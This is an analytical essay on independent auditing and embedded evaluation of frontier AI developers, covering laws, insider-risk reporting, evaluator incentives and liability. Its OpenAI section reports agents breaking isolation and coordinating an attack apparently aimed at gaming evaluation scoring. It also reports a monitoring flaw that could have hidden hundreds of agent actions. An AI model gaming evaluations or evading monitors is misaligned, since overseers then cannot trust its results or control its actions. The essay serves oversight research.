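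Illinois goes further than California and New York on independent checking. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits will reveal more about insiders if auditors can ask for access logs and interview staff than if they must rely on the company's description of its controls. Developers covered by the law can operate for more than a year before audits become compulsory.

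The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, while SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Crowell & Moring report that California enacted laws in autumn 2026 creating a process for validating AI auditors. This could exclude unqualified firms, but a company could still choose the most accommodating of the qualified auditors. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would combine independent evaluation with rules on internal risk management and corporate governance.

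### A confidential report on insiders

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a common format for reports on how developers use their own models. A developer would write a new report when it began using a system riskier than any it had released. A system might be riskier because it was more capable, had fewer safety filters, or had been trained in a way that made hidden misbehaviour harder to rule out. The developer would have 14 days to update a report if new facts undermined its argument, and would otherwise report every three months.

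Each report would make a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the internal use is acceptably safe. The company would have to show only that its internal system added little to the risk from models and tools already available to the public, not that there was no risk. It would also have to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain why it left out any recommended evidence.

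The report would cover insiders' motive, means and opportunity. Records of vetting and conduct would serve as evidence of motive. For means, the company would report whether its internal model helps experts develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons more than public models do, and whether the model refuses dangerous requests from authorised staff. For opportunity, it would count the employees and contractors at each level of access, including those who can use versions without safety filters or reach the weights of retired but still powerful models. It would also describe its logs, approval rules and confidential channels for staff whom outsiders are trying to recruit. Security testers would play insiders helped by a foreign intelligence service.

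The access counts are probably the most useful numbers, because they help a regulator estimate risk without identifying the malicious employees. Suppose again that one employee in a thousand is malicious. The chance that at least one person with access to the unfiltered model is malicious is about 4% if 40 people have access and about 55% if 800 do. A regulator could ask the company why the other 760 people need access.

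Delaney and colleagues would send all of this to regulators in the confidential annex, to keep it from malicious insiders. They would publish more of the report on misbehaviour by the AI systems themselves. Companies rarely publish reports of security tests for the same reason. This is a good reason to withhold the methods, but a weaker reason to withhold every total.

A regulator holding confidential annexes from several developers would also become a new target, because together the annexes would describe the weaknesses of all of them. Delaney and colleagues concede that their system can work only as well as regulators can assess the reports they receive.

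### What outsiders learned at OpenAI

OpenAI let METR study records of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

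METR had an unusually good opportunity to investigate motive because the agents had written out much of their reasoning, and a human suspect leaves no comparable record. But METR could only say what the motive seemed to be, since a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced its behavior.

The investigation depended on access that OpenAI granted. METR could compare records and notice contradictions, but it had no power to search for records it had not received. The agents' messages also could not show why OpenAI had monitored them so poorly, or whether managers had ignored warnings. California's attorney general is better placed to answer those questions, because his office can use a lawsuit to seek internal emails and sworn testimony. In its November complaint against OpenAI, the office treats the attack as one of 80 incidents involving a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI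 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has not yet answered these allegations at trial.

In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, and the computers they used never left the premises. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. An employee directing such agents could presumably have benefited from the same gap.

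OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive material. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The exercise therefore helped OpenAI much more than it helped anyone trying to decide whether to trust the company.

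### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access comparable to an employee's. They could watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to the people making them. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

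Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted several evaluators at each company, with full control over what they write and direct access to the board. They said companies should not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or punish them for unflattering conclusions.

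Anthropic had already announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

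| | What the AI Evaluator Forum wants | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as highly privileged employees have | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Information relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Candid and one-to-one | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
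| Publication | Evaluators decide | Anthropic cannot block it | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
| Removal of secrets | Only on narrow grounds and for a limited time | Narrow categories, including customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Both evaluators can tell readers when removed material affects their conclusions. This is an important improvement on the summer exercise, because readers can then trust those conclusions less.

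But OpenAI's version gives assessors much less access than employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

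The rules on conversations are the most serious weakness for detecting insider threats. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so that employee could not privately report a manager for bypassing a control. Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the evaluators establish it independently. This rule can keep rumours out of a report, but it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm an accurate account. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo Research may at least disclose the refusal.

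The term "embedded" also covers quite different arrangements. So far, METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. This may make models safer, but it gives outsiders little independent evidence.

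All four OpenAI assessments concern how the models behave or how the company tests and monitors them. None is mainly a search for employees who steal secrets or executives who misuse privileged access. METR's work at Anthropic also covers the company's practices and incidents, so METR has a better chance of noticing such people.

### Who pays and who can end the access

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Accenture also helps businesses use Anthropic's models under a commercial partnership from 2025, which seems hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition about other significant business. Anthropic says it would eventually prefer public money or a common fund to pay for such evaluations.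 METR is meant to pay for its own work at Anthropic, which removes one source of pressure.

A company can influence an evaluator it doesn't pay, because it can end the evaluator's access. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI will presumably be more valuable to Apollo if a second period follows. An evaluator might soften a paragraph without being dishonest, because it sincerely believes that keeping its access will do more good than one harsh report.

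A 2013 field experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

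AI regulators could adopt the random assignment and the common fund fairly easily. Repeating the measurements is harder, because a second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but no instrument measures whether a company's account of its insider controls is complete. A second team could still repeat a sample of interviews, or try to copy a harmless file that the company says nobody can remove.

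Rotating evaluators would also help, because an evaluator who must leave after three years has less reason to please the company in the third year. But a new team needs time to learn complicated systems, and a company could exploit its ignorance. Replacing a third of the evaluators each year would keep some experience on the team while bringing in people with fewer ties to the company.

### A small profession with a great deal of access

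Good evaluators need to understand frontier models, security and how organisations hide problems. Few people understand all three, and the developers they would evaluate can pay them more. The EU code provides for cases where a signatory looks for qualified external evaluators and finds none.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams and decades of procedure. Six people could spend most of their time reading what the company produces, which is a good reason to treat a favourable report as covering only what they had time to examine. A small team can still make useful discoveries, since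 the two researchers at OpenAI found serious weaknesses in three weeks.

Money alone won't solve the shortage. If Anthropic and Accenture each spend $1 billion over five years, the combined $400 million a year could pay for 800 specialists at $500,000 each. But 800 people with the right skills and no ties to a developer probably don't exist. Training auditors from other industries would help with access controls and record-keeping, which resemble controls in banks, but less with judging whether a model has a hidden loyalty.

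Companies can also acquire or hire their evaluators. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. An evaluator who hopes for such an offer, or for a job, has a reason to please the company even if the current contract is fair. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they had assessed would reduce this temptation, but it would make them even harder to recruit.

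Every evaluator given access is another insider. CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Six more people add little risk among 3,000 employees, but they add more if only 40 people have the same access. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to place someone in a small nonprofit than in a developer with a large security department.

Some precautions are easy to take. Evaluators can read code on a company computer without taking a copy, and they rarely need to hold the weights to study a model's behaviour. Developers can log what evaluators open and require a second approval for exports, as they would for employees. Accompanying evaluators everywhere is more of a problem, because it reveals to the company what they are looking for and may discourage staff from speaking. Logs create a similar problem unless someone other than the managers under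 review controls them.

### More than one checker, and courts

Using several evaluators reduces dependence on any one. If three evaluators each had a 50% chance of missing a problem and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 12.5% chance that all three missed it. But if they all relied on the same incomplete company records, they could all miss it together. Several evaluators are therefore most useful when they get their evidence in different ways, such as from technical tests, staff interviews and legal demands for documents.

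Liability applies after harm has occurred, so nobody has to predict who will cause it. A company that might have to pay for the damage has a reason to close gaps that evaluators report, especially since the report could later be evidence that the company knew about them. The Cato Institute argues that audits would help courts distinguish recklessness from accident.

The incentive is weakest for the worst harms. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above SB 53's $500 million threshold, while a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. Companies may also prefer lenient checks if a certificate protects them from liability in court. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some claims. Making auditors liable for careless work would counter this, though some auditors would then refuse difficult assignments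 or insist on a narrower scope.

Governments can compel evidence that private evaluators can't, but officials have ambitions and loyalties too. In October 2026, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by the director of national intelligence and three other senior officials. Crowell & Moring report that its purpose includes ensuring that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology. That is a legitimate aim, but an official responsible for keeping that lead may be reluctant to stop the country's most advanced developer. The same official might also want to use the developer's strongest models for surveillance or political advantage, and an outsider could not reliably distinguish that motive from an interest in national security.

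No single office should control both the evaluators' access and the publication of their findings. A federal agency could inspect secret material while state attorneys general enforce their own laws and a legislature questions the agency. European regulators have separate powers over models sold in their market. These bodies will duplicate some work and sometimes contradict one another, which is expensive for companies, but an official who wanted to suppress a finding would have to persuade people who answer to different voters.
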